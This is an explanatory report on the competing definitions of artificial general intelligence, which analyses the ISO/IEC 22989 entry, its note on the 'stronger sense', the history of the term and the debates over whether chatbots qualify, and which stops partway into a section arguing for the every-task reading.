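# How artificial general intelligence is defined: a broad range of tasks or every task a human can perform

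## Where the term comes from and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence whose abilities extend across many kinds of task instead of one. Beyond that, people disagree about what the term means. Some use it for a system that does a wide variety of things tolerably well, and others for a system that can do everything a human can. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, includes the first meaning in its definition and the second in a note underneath. The disagreement matters in practice because companies and investors have committed enormous sums to building AGI, and in September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. That month, the science writer George Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions the field reached AGI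 several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### Basic terms

Most explanations of AGI start with its opposite, narrow AI, which is software built for a defined task. Narrow AI can be extraordinarily good at that task. Discover's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind* gives the example of a program that beats a Go master but can't drive a car. Similarly, a program that spots tumours can't translate Arabic into French. According to *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, a general system differs because it can apply what it has learned in one setting to another without being retrained for each new job.

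A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word. To predict text well, it has to pick up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. The finished program will attempt almost anything a user can put into words, even though predicting the next word sounds as narrow a task as playing chess. An AI agent is usually a language model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that works through many steps towards a goal instead of giving a single answer.

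Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) describes a benchmark as a collection of problems with their correct responses. Roitblat objects that a correct response doesn't reveal how the system reached it, so a system may pass by a method that works only on that test. This is often tolerable for narrow AI, because the test and the job are nearly the same, but a test of general ability can only sample from a range of tasks that nobody has listed in full.

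ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary standard from two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Experts from companies, governments and universities agree on technical rules and terms through these bodies. The standard sets the meaning of terms in other standards, and in any law or contract that refers to it. It doesn't test products, and publishing a definition of AGI doesn't commit either body to a view on whether any product meets it.

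### From Simon's forecast to a book title

The ambition to build machines with the range of the human mind is much older than the term "artificial general intelligence." In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied." His more famous forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do," is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts of many early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960.

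He also found that the sentence is a weaker claim in context than it appears to be alone. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some occupations, including work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. In economics, comparative advantage means that a machine able to do one job may still be worth more doing another. Simon was therefore forecasting what machines could do, and he still expected people to keep a fair amount of work. Anyone who defines AGI by "work" has to say whether they mean that machines can do the work or that machines replace the people who do it.

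Some early researchers hoped that one hard task, usually chess, could stand in for the whole range. According to a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes, the young scientists of the 1950s and 60s believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. But Roitblat points out that the successful programs turned chess into a search through a tree of moves and countermoves, and a program that searches such a tree can't apply that skill to other tasks.

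By the early to mid 1970s, most researchers had grown wary of promising general machines. The commercial successes that followed were expert systems, which each did one specialist job. The best known, R1, helped configure customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Talking about anything broader became slightly disreputable. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher during the field's lean years in the 1990s, told Musser that anyone who spoke of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase."

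The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside that community. Mark Gubrud used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where he was worried about arms races, especially a military production system that could run without people. He applied it to systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Under this definition, a system qualifies if it can take the human brain's place in the operation.

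The phrase was later coined a second time. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI." He thought the title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but used it, and learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Peter Voss, a contributor to the book, gave a slightly different account, telling Intel's interviewer Camille Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the term together.

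By August 2002, when the term was five years old, Voss had used it in print with a different meaning from Gubrud's. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, understood general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything," and wanted a system that could acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills by itself. Gubrud's test was whether a machine could do the work, while Voss's was whether it could learn to do it. A system built with every industrial skill that never learned another would meet most of Gubrud's requirements and almost none of Voss's.

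### Range, level and mind

Many disagreements about AGI arise because people conflate the range of tasks a system can attempt, how well it performs them, and whether it has a mind.

A system's range of tasks is independent of its level of performance. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more reliably than any person, so its level is superhuman, but it can only do arithmetic. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they could attempt a poem, a translation or a piece of advice. Musser draws this contrast in reporting the views of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who concludes from it that AGI came with language. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because the models of the day could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Someone who thinks AGI must also be good at what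 it does will find that absurd, even if they agree with the two men on every fact about the models.

Goertzel made a similar distinction in 2011, between the generality of an intelligence and its degree. He added that no real system will ever be totally general, since every one will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. If he is right, as seems almost certain, systems can only be more or less general, and any threshold for calling one "general" is a choice. The level of ability required is also a choice. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. He and the other pioneers expected machines to pass it and reach artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. Agüera y Arcas thinks many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

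Even range can mean several things. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight notions of generality used in machine learning. For example, a system may be general because it already performs many tasks, or because people could train it for any task. It may also handle tasks absent from its training, accept many kinds of data, or pursue many kinds of goal. The paper concludes that researchers should give up AGI as the field's guiding aim, partly because disputes about the definition are often disputes about what people value. People who accept this account of the disputes may still need a definition, such as a judge interpreting a contract that uses the term.

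Debates about whether machines can have minds use terms that overlap with those used to discuss artificial general intelligence, which causes confusion. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle distinguished weak AI, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands. He named strong AI in order to argue against it. In his thought experiment, the subject of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. With a good enough rulebook, his replies look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

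Even if Searle was right that the room doesn't understand the messages, it still answers them. A definition of AGI based only on tasks therefore doesn't depend on whether a system understands anything. Gubrud had made the same point in 1997, when he said his machines did not have to be "conscious." Confusion persists because the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel avoided the phrase partly because Searle had used it first and partly out of politeness, since it implies that other AI is weak, and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a strong player.

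### The choices in a definition

Setting mind aside leaves range and level, and applying either to an actual system requires further decisions. A definition can leave many of these decisions to the reader, as Gubrud's does and as a more recent one does in *AGI*, a short briefing by METR. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term for AI that automates nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would do it, even on complex projects that take months.

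| Choice | Gubrud | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | The vast majority of non-physical work, months-long projects included |
| Physical tasks too? | Unclear: the machine replaces the brain, but the examples include piloting an airplane | No |
| How well? | Well enough to be usable in a human's place | At expert level |
| Compared with whom? | The human brain, no particular person's | Experts |
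| With what tools and help? | Not stated | "Automates" suggests little human help; tools not stated |
| One system or several? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who judges? | Not stated | Not stated |

A definition's threshold is the level of performance it requires, and its comparison group is the people whose performance sets the standard. Each must be decided separately because "human level" specifies neither. Most adults can't translate Arabic into French at all, so a mediocre translation program outperforms the typical adult but does worse than a professional translator. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting, within three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of "an average human being," one able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it, according to Muehlhauser, but the quotation still illustrates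 definition by example. It names a comparison group and includes physical work, but doesn't specify how well the machine must perform each task.

It is easy to overlook the tools and human help a system relies on. Today's language models can use other programs to cover their weak spots, much as an accountant uses a spreadsheet, and a definition may or may not allow this. Human help is harder to see. Roitblat describes a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues that compared physicians with a language model working alone at diagnosis. The researchers spent considerable time refining the model's instructions, whereas the physicians who had access to a model wrote theirs in minutes. In Roitblat's view, the study measured the quality of the instructions. That may understate the model's contribution, since it did produce the diagnoses, but whether it worked "alone" is debatable.

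A definition must also settle what counts as one system. Fortune (2021) assumed that AGI would be "a single piece of software" able to handle multiple tasks. This condition excludes a collection of narrow programs behind a router that sends each task to the right one. The condition is harder to apply when a language model sends a chess position to a chess engine and reports the answer, because the user sees one assistant where an engineer sees two programs.

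How many of these choices a definition must settle explicitly depends on who will use it. Standards writers want wording that committees with different purposes can share, so they accept some vagueness to get agreement. People who draft contracts need more precision. If a payment or a right depends on AGI, they need an event that a court or a panel can recognise and date, so who judges may matter more to them than the list of tasks. Legislators have to let a company work out in advance whether a rule covers its product. Forecasters need a question that will one day have a definite answer. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when there would be computing systems "exhibiting intelligence at [the] adult human level." Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within twenty years and 42% said more than fifty, but the question specified no tasks and no test, so two respondents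 who gave different dates may have been thinking of different machines. Someone reading a company's announcement can try out a system that already exists, but often doesn't know which definition the company had in mind.

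## What ISO/IEC 22989 says

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines AGI in entry 3.1.14. The entry lists "general AI" first and gives "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms. It defines the term as a type of AI system that handles "a broad range of tasks" with "a satisfactory level of performance." The first of two notes refers the reader to narrow AI for comparison. According to the second, people often use AGI "in a stronger sense," to mean systems that can do "all tasks that a human can perform."

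In this report, the "broad reading" of AGI is the meaning given in the definition, and the "strong reading" is the meaning given in the second note. The strong reading is unrelated to Searle's strong AI.

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI standards, prepared the text. Several neighbouring entries cite an older standard as their source. For example, the definition of "inference" comes from a 2015 vocabulary of information technology. The AGI entry cites none, so SC 42 apparently wrote the wording itself. The standard came out in July 2022, before chatbots were a mass product. ChatGPT was released that November.

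### The terms inside the definition

The AGI entry has cross-references to the definitions of "AI system" and "task," and each of these brings in conditions of its own.

Entry 3.1.4 defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts and recommendations "for a given set of human-defined objectives." Since AGI is a type of AI system, this condition applies to AGI too. Read strictly, the definition excludes a machine that chose all its own objectives, however capable it was, although many people picture such a machine when they hear the term "AGI."

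SC 42 probably didn't intend the strict reading. Entry 3.1.5 defines autonomy as a system's capacity to modify its "intended domain of use or goal" without outside control, so SC 42 allowed for systems that change their own goals. The two entries can be reconciled if people set the overall objectives and the system chooses goals along the way, as an AI agent does when it breaks a job into steps. The terms clause doesn't specify how far those goals may change before the objectives stop being "human-defined."

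According to a note to the entry for "AI system," such systems operate with "varying levels of automation." A system that needs a person to check every step therefore counts as an AI system, and the AGI entry doesn't require more independence than that. METR's definition is stricter on this point because METR reserves the term for AI that automates the work.

Entry 3.1.24 defines narrow AI as AI "focused on defined tasks" that serve to solve "a specific problem." A system that isn't narrow AI isn't necessarily AGI, although the two entries refer to each other and look like opposites. A home assistant that sets timers, plays music and locks the front door has several defined tasks and no single problem to solve, yet few people would call its range broad. The first large language models also met neither definition, because they had the range but didn't perform well enough.

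The standard also defines "performance," in entry 3.1.25, as a "measurable result," although the AGI entry doesn't cross-reference it. A note allows the findings to be quantitative or qualitative, so a benchmark score would qualify, as would a set of written opinions from people who used the system. The definition rules out very little, but someone who calls a system's performance satisfactory should be able to point to a result, not just a general impression that the system is clever.

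The entry for "task," 3.1.35, matters most. A task is an "action required to achieve a specific goal." According to its first note, the action can be physical or cognitive, which bears on whether AGI needs a body, and the examples run from producing a translation to navigating through a physical space. A second note gives examples of another kind, all of them standard operations in statistics and machine learning:

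- classification, which sorts items into categories, as a spam filter does
- regression, which estimates a number, such as the price of a house
- ranking, which puts items in order
- clustering, which groups similar items when nobody has named the groups in advance
- dimensionality reduction, which boils many measurements down to a few

The two notes describe tasks of very different sizes. Free statistics software performs all five operations, and nobody thinks it is AGI. Translating a novel is one task under the first note, although it involves thousands of separate decisions. The number of tasks a system can do depends on how finely someone divides them, and SC 42 gives no rule for dividing them. "Broad range" must therefore refer to the variety of tasks, not their number. Note 2 to the AGI entry supports this reading, since it has "a wide variety of tasks" where the definition has a broad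 range. But variety has no unit, so two people who agree on everything a system can do may still disagree about whether its range is broad.

### Substituting one definition into another

ISO and IEC have common drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2. Under these rules a definition must be able to replace its term wherever the term occurs, which gives readers a simple way to test an entry. If they replace "tasks" and "performance" in the AGI entry with their definitions, AGI becomes an AI system that addresses:

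> a broad range of actions required to achieve a specific goal, with a satisfactory level of measurable result

Taken literally, this describes many actions that serve one goal. A self-driving taxi fits that description because it tracks pedestrians, predicts what other drivers will do, changes lanes and brakes, all to get a passenger to an address. But ISO's web page for the general public, *What is artificial intelligence (AI)?*, lists self-driving cars as an example of narrow AI. The taxi also fits the standard's own entry for narrow AI, because it has defined tasks and solves a specific problem. Under this literal reading, the taxi is therefore both general and narrow AI.

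SC 42 surely meant a range of actions that each have their own goal. That correction restores the contrast between narrow and general AI and clarifies it. A system that serves one goal is narrow, however many different things it does to reach that goal, while a general system can serve many unrelated goals. This is a better test than counting tasks, and it explains why a statistics package doesn't feel general even though it performs many operations. The test is still incomplete, because goals can be defined as narrowly or as broadly as tasks, and "running a household" could count as one goal.

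The table puts both readings through the choices that Gubrud's and METR's definitions also had to face.

| Choice | Broad reading (the definition) | Strong reading (Note 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | A broad range, with no list or minimum | All tasks that a human can perform |
| Physical tasks too? | They count as tasks, but nothing makes them compulsory | Yes, if "all" means all |
| How well? | Satisfactorily | Not stated |
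| Compared with whom? | Nobody | "A human," no particular one |
| With what tools and help? | Any level of automation; tools not stated | The same |
| One system or several? | One engineered system, which can have many components | Not stated |
| Who judges? | Not stated | Not stated |

In the broad reading, the most important word is "satisfactory," and whether a result is satisfactory depends on who needs it and what for. A translated menu that gets one dish wrong may satisfy a tourist but not a diner with a nut allergy. The entry doesn't specify whether users, experts or some other group must be satisfied, so a seller who is satisfied with a product can apply the term to it without contradicting the definition.

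A system's failures also count for little under this definition. Suppose a system attempts a thousand varied tasks, does nine hundred well and fails the rest. The nine hundred are a broad range of tasks, and the system performs them satisfactorily, so it meets the definition. A critic has to argue that the successes are too few or too alike, whereas under the strong reading they could refute the claim by finding one task the system fails. Perhaps SC 42 meant that performance should be satisfactory across some range as a whole, failures included, but the entry gives no criteria for deciding which tasks belong to that range.

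A standard vocabulary can be more precise than this. The IEC's electrical vocabulary, for instance, puts the usual upper limit of "low voltage" at 1,000 volts for alternating current. But engineers had agreed on the volt long before anyone needed that definition, while SC 42 had no existing unit of generality to use in 2022. To include a number, the committee would have had to invent a measure and persuade every national delegation to accept it.

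The vagueness also does less harm in a vocabulary than it would elsewhere. According to its scope, the standard supports the writing of other standards and communication between interested parties, and the people who write those other documents can add what the entry lacks. But they may not notice that anything is missing. One retailer's catalogue page for the ISO/IEC text recommends it for procurement requirements and contract clauses. That is sound advice for a term like "training data", but a contract that copies the AGI entry without adding to it doesn't list the tasks, set a pass mark, or name who decides whether a system has passed.

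### What Note 2 does

The Directives set different rules for two kinds of note. An ordinary note, under a paragraph or a table, can't contain requirements, and readers must be able to use the document without it. A note to entry, which appears under a definition, adds information to the entry, which can include instructions or even requirements about how to use the term. Readers therefore can't dismiss Note 2 merely because it is a note, and have to judge it by its wording.

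Note 2 records that people often use AGI in "a stronger sense," which implies that the definition above it has a weaker one. The note leaves that definition unchanged. It also doesn't require or recommend the stronger sense, since it contains neither "shall" nor "should," the words ISO and IEC use for requirements and recommendations.

Other notes in the standard clarify how to interpret its terms. The note on physical and cognitive actions explains what "action" covers in the definition of a task, so a reader who ignored it could misapply that definition. A note in the entry for "knowledge" states that in AI the word "does not imply a cognitive capability," contrary to its use in some other fields. SC 42 could have written a similar note warning readers that the standard does not use the stronger sense of AGI, but it neither did so nor endorsed that sense.

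The note also cites no evidence that people "often" mean AI that can do everything a human can. The claim is still easy to believe, because Gubrud's and METR's definitions are both much closer to "every task" than to "a broad range of tasks", though neither quite covers all tasks.

A document that uses AGI "as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" adopts the broad reading, whether or not its writers realised this. Writers who want the strong reading need to specify it, for instance by citing Note 2 or writing the words out. Anyone who reports that ISO defines AGI as AI that can do everything a human can has mistaken the note for the definition.

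### Does a chatbot qualify?

By the wording of entry 3.1.14, a present-day chatbot such as ChatGPT is AGI. It is an engineered system that produces content, and its objectives are defined by people, first at the company that trains it and then by its users. Users ask it to translate a letter, find the fault in a program or help plan a funeral. These goals are unrelated, so the range is broad on the better reading of "task." On its own web page, ISO credits generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, with writing code, composing music and producing articles "indistinguishable from human work." If that is true, it is hard to see how the results could be unsatisfactory.

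Under the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived by 2023 is close to a routine use of the term, though it sounds extravagant to most people.

But the same web page calls AGI "purely speculative," with "no practical examples" in real life. According to ISO, AGI could in theory take on any human job, "whether it's cleaning, coding or scientific research." The page's list of what AGI might one day do includes surgery and childcare, but also writing essays and poems, holding conversations, making music, programming and detecting fraud. Elsewhere the page presents several of these as things AI already does.

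The simplest explanation is that the page uses the strong reading, under which AGI must be able to do any human job. No chatbot can clean a kitchen, so chatbots don't qualify and the page doesn't contradict the standard. This explains the remark about cleaning, but not an earlier paragraph, in which ISO describes general AI as handling "a broad range of tasks with human-like proficiency." That is nearly the standard's definition, with human-like proficiency in place of satisfactory performance. The page moves from a broad range of tasks to every human job within three short paragraphs, with no sign that its writers noticed the change.

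The page discusses ChatGPT under a separate heading and doesn't classify it as either narrow or general AI. It does list chatbots as narrow AI, but these are the scripted chatbots of an earlier period. Its example is a customer-support program on a shopping site that answers routine enquiries, and a later passage describes chatbots as following programmed rules and unable to adapt.

Critics have better arguments for excluding chatbots. One is that satisfactory performance includes reliability, so a system that gives sound medical advice nine times out of ten and dangerous advice the tenth time isn't performing satisfactorily. That is true of medical advice, but nine out of ten is good enough for suggesting recipes or correcting the grammar of an email, and there are enough undemanding tasks to make up a broad range. Another argument is that SC 42 may not have meant to include chatbots. In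 early 2022 few people expected a consumer product to attempt so many tasks within the year, so the committee may well have thought that only future systems would manage a broad range. That is a reason to doubt that its members would call ChatGPT AGI, but it doesn't change what the definition covers.

The web page is publicity, not a second ISO definition. Experts from the national bodies write and vote on the text of a standard. The page also claims, under the heading "Zero human error," that AI "never slips up or gets distracted," although every chatbot makes mistakes. But it probably reaches far more people than entry 3.1.14 does, and they will believe that ISO reserves the term for a machine that can do any job.

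The page also gives "strong AI" as another name for AGI. Entry 3.1.14 doesn't list that name among the synonyms, and clause 5.2 of the standard is titled "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI."

Digital NSW's *A common understanding*, a glossary from the Australian state government of New South Wales, offers simplified definitions from leading standards, but its entry for AGI differs from ISO/IEC 22989. The entry describes AI that can perform "any intellectual task that a human being can do." ISO/IEC 22989 contains no such definition. "Any" goes well beyond a broad range, and "intellectual" leaves out the physical tasks that Note 2 seems to include. A public servant who relied on the glossary would think that chatbots fall far short of the official meaning of AGI, although they arguably meet the main wording of the international standard.

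### Adoption and pending amendments

Australia adopted the international text unchanged as Standards Australia's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023). In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 22989, published as *Information technology* (CEN/CENELEC, 2023). Their members are the national bodies of 34 countries, including the EU states, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Britain already had its own edition, dated September 2022, and BSI (2023), the British standards body, renumbered it to match the European one. Slovakia and Denmark issued national editions of the CEN/CENELEC text.

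The many national adoptions make the definition easy to cite, but they are weak evidence that anyone agrees with it. The national bodies adopted the whole vocabulary, which is about 60 pages long and has 35 terms in its first group alone, including AGI. A delegation that disliked the AGI entry is unlikely to have rejected the entire standard over it. Adoption also doesn't make the definition law. BSI warns buyers that compliance with a British Standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations."

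ISO and IEC have released the text to the public free of charge, according to BABL AI's *ISO and IEC Release AI Definitions to the Public*. A corrected version of the French text, ISO/IEC's *Technologies de l'information — Intelligence artificielle — Concepts et terminologie relatifs à l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), followed in December 2025. The corrections concern only the translation, but the cover now carries the label "document horizontal," which ISO and IEC use for texts that committees in many fields are supposed to draw on, so the wording of such texts tends to spread.

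SC 42 has been working on changes to the standard since before that correction. It registered a first amendment in October 2023, and a committee ballot on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* opened a year later. The national bodies then voted on a full draft between 25 August and 17 November 2025. That draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is subtitled "Generative AI" and adds terms that the 2022 text was too early to include, such as "prompt," "token" and "large language model."

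The draft amendment does not change the definition of AGI. It lists its changes in page order, starting with new entries on page 6 of the standard, and the AGI entry is on page 3. SC 42 drafted the amendment three years after ChatGPT's release, explicitly to update its vocabulary for generative AI, but proposed no change to the wording under which ChatGPT seems to qualify as AGI. Nothing in the draft shows whether the committee was satisfied with that definition or left it alone because the amendment was about generative AI.

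The draft adds an entry for "foundation model", which it defines as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, "a wide range of tasks in one or more domains." Foundation models are the large models on which developers build chatbots and many other products. The new definition is very similar to the older entry's definition of AGI, even though it describes ordinary commercial technology.

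In this vocabulary, a foundation model, like any model, is a representation of something, such as a set of data or a process, while AGI is a whole system that may contain a model along with an interface, a memory and other programs. A foundation model also doesn't have to do the tasks already, as long as someone could readily adapt it to them. It can stay within a single domain, such as medical images, and there is no mention of satisfactory performance in its definition.

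These differences separate a foundation model from AGI, but they do little to separate AGI from a product built on a foundation model. Suppose a company adapts a foundation model that works across many domains and puts it into a chatbot. The chatbot is a system, not just a model, and it does the tasks instead of merely being adaptable to them. If it does them satisfactorily, it meets the AGI entry's requirements. Under the draft it would also be a "generative AI system," an AI system that aims to generate new content, and neither entry prevents a system from being both.

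The draft's definition of a large language model raises a smaller version of the same problem. Such a model "facilitates a variety of" language tasks, and a note gives text generation, summarisation, translation and classification as examples. The vocabulary would then have three expressions for breadth ("variety" here, "wide range" for foundation models and "broad range" for AGI) and no indication of whether they differ in degree. The wording most likely varies because different people drafted the entries at different times.

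The draft's wording could still change, and ISO and IEC forbid calling a draft an International Standard before publication. In June 2026, the catalogue record for the Slovenian edition of the ISO/IEC draft still listed it as unpublished and gave 17 March 2027 as the publication date. The 2022 edition, without amendments, was in force that spring.

SC 42 is also working on a second amendment. It registered ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* on 26 October 2025, while the vote on the first amendment was still open. The German standards body DIN's record, *Information technology*, lists the work under SC 42's group on foundational standards. Unlike the first amendment, the second has no subtitle, and neither record gives its subject, so it is unclear whether it will change the AGI entry.

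## Choosing between a broad range and all human tasks

A system that could do every task a human can perform except write a decent sonnet would easily meet the broad reading of ISO/IEC 22989, but not the strong reading, which requires every task.

This difference matters more as people try more tasks. Under the broad reading, trying a new task can only strengthen the claim that a system is AGI, whereas under the strong reading a failure disproves the claim and a success can't prove it. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a mathematical paper on whether AGI has a coherent definition, makes a similar point about all worst-case standards, under which adding one badly chosen task lowers the overall score to the score on that task.

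Some definitions fall between a broad range of tasks and every human task. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes AGI as at least as capable as a human "at most tasks," so a system that can't write a sonnet could still qualify.

### Which human?

"All tasks that a human can perform" could mean the tasks that every human can do, that a typical human can do, or that at least one human can do. The first meaning includes almost no tasks, because newborn babies can do very little. The last includes the work of concert pianists, chess grandmasters and the best living mathematicians.

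In ordinary English, "every task a human can perform" usually includes any task that at least one human can perform, just as "all the tricks a dog can learn" includes tricks that only a few clever dogs master. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses this meaning in an interview with CMSWire, where he defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all." He includes the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists, so the system must be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture in mathematics, not just solve an existing one.

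Other people mean someone more ordinary, like the "average human being" in the quotation attributed to Minsky. Majumdar objects that no such standard exists, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities into one measure. That is a good reason to specify which people a definition refers to, but not to give up on the comparison, since employers and examiners routinely compare people with chosen groups.

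Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social and collective, so comparing AI with an isolated individual is misleading. Designing an airliner, for example, takes many people working together. Taken literally, "a human" excludes such work under all three meanings.

### Three people, ten tasks and one AI

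An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Ada is an auditor, Ben is a literary translator and Cleo is a composer. The ten tasks in the example are all mental, because whether to count physical tasks is a separate decision.

| Task | Ada | Ben | Cleo | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise a news article | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Write a letter of complaint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
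| 3. Plan a week's meals on a budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Fill in a tax return | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Chat in Spanish | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Run a year-long project unsupervised | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7. Audit a company's accounts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 8. Translate an Arabic novel into French | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9. Compose a symphony that orchestras want to play | No | No | Yes | No |
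| 10. Multiply two thirty-digit numbers in a second | No | No | No | Yes |

The AI does eight of the tasks and each person does six, so it outperforms every person by count. Whether it can do "all tasks that a human can perform" depends on which person it is compared with.

| Meaning of "a human" | Tasks that count | The AI's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 1 to 3 | 3 of 3 | Passes |
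| Most of the group | 1 to 6 | 5 of 6 | Fails |
| At least one of the group | 1 to 9 | 7 of 9 | Fails |
| Ben | 1 to 5, and 8 | 6 of 6 | Passes |

In this example, neither the AI nor anyone in the group matches the "typical human". Most of the group can do each of the first six tasks, but nobody can do all six, because Ada doesn't know Spanish, Ben never finishes a project and Cleo can't manage her taxes.

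The size of the group also matters, because adding people can only shorten the list of tasks that everyone can do and can only lengthen the list that someone can do. With eight billion people, the "everyone" test is trivial to pass, while the "someone" test requires matching every living record-holder. Changing "a human" to "any human" doesn't help, since "what any human can do" could mean either. A definition would be clearer with "at least one living person" or "most adults in this country," even though these phrases are clumsy.

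### The case for a broad range

One of the better arguments for the broad reading compares AI with individual people. Four academics at the University of California San Diego (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, they start from the premise that individual people have general intelligence. No individual can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence can't require doing every cognitive task.

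The reasoning is sound and counts heavily against using the "at least one human" test to measure intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models are intelligent enough to qualify. To show that, the four academics cite evidence in rising tiers, from ordinary conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, to revolutionary discoveries. They think the models have passed every tier but the last, which few humans reach. A defender of the strong reading can also reply that AGI was never meant to match one person. If the worry is that machines could take over all human work, a system that can replace Ben but not Ada or Cleo falls short.

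In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig draw the line between narrow and general differently. They list five ways in which the models of the time were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they handled, the languages they used and their ability to take instructions. Most of the argument depends on the last. Through in-context learning, a model learns a task from the user's request, without further training. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms," which the user defines in the prompt as opposites with the same number of letters.

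Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that a system is narrow if engineers settle its tasks in advance, even when there are many of them. By contrast, they don't consider a model capable of in-context learning narrow, because it can take on any task a user can describe, including tasks its designers never imagined. They accept that such a model may be bad at many of these tasks, and they want a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a single verdict. They compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

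Agüera y Arcas has since gone further, telling Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis accused the two men of moving the goalposts. By Marcus's account, Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, also thought they had lowered the standard. Marcus and Davis added that unplanned uses don't make a thing generally intelligent. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people later used them to mine cryptocurrency, but nobody calls the chips AGI.

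The comparison with graphics chips is weaker than it looks, because a programmer has to work out how the chip will do each new job, while a language model's user only has to describe it. Marcus and Davis had a stronger objection to the essay's claim that models could "competently" do almost any information task that people can pose in words and score. They listed failures, including five-digit multiplication, which Marcus's nine-year-old did better. Those were failures of 2023 models, so citing them today proves little. But the objection still matters, because the essay left open whether models perform well enough. In-context learning shows that a system can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, but the ISO/IEC definition also requires satisfactory results.

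### The case for every task

Defining AGI as the ability to perform every human task is closer to what some of the field's founders hoped for. Simon's forecast of a range "coextensive" with that of the human mind allows no large exceptions, and Gubrud's "essentially any phase" of industrial or military operations allows very few. On this view, anyone who calls a merely versatile system AGI is claiming the prestige of a much bigger achievement.

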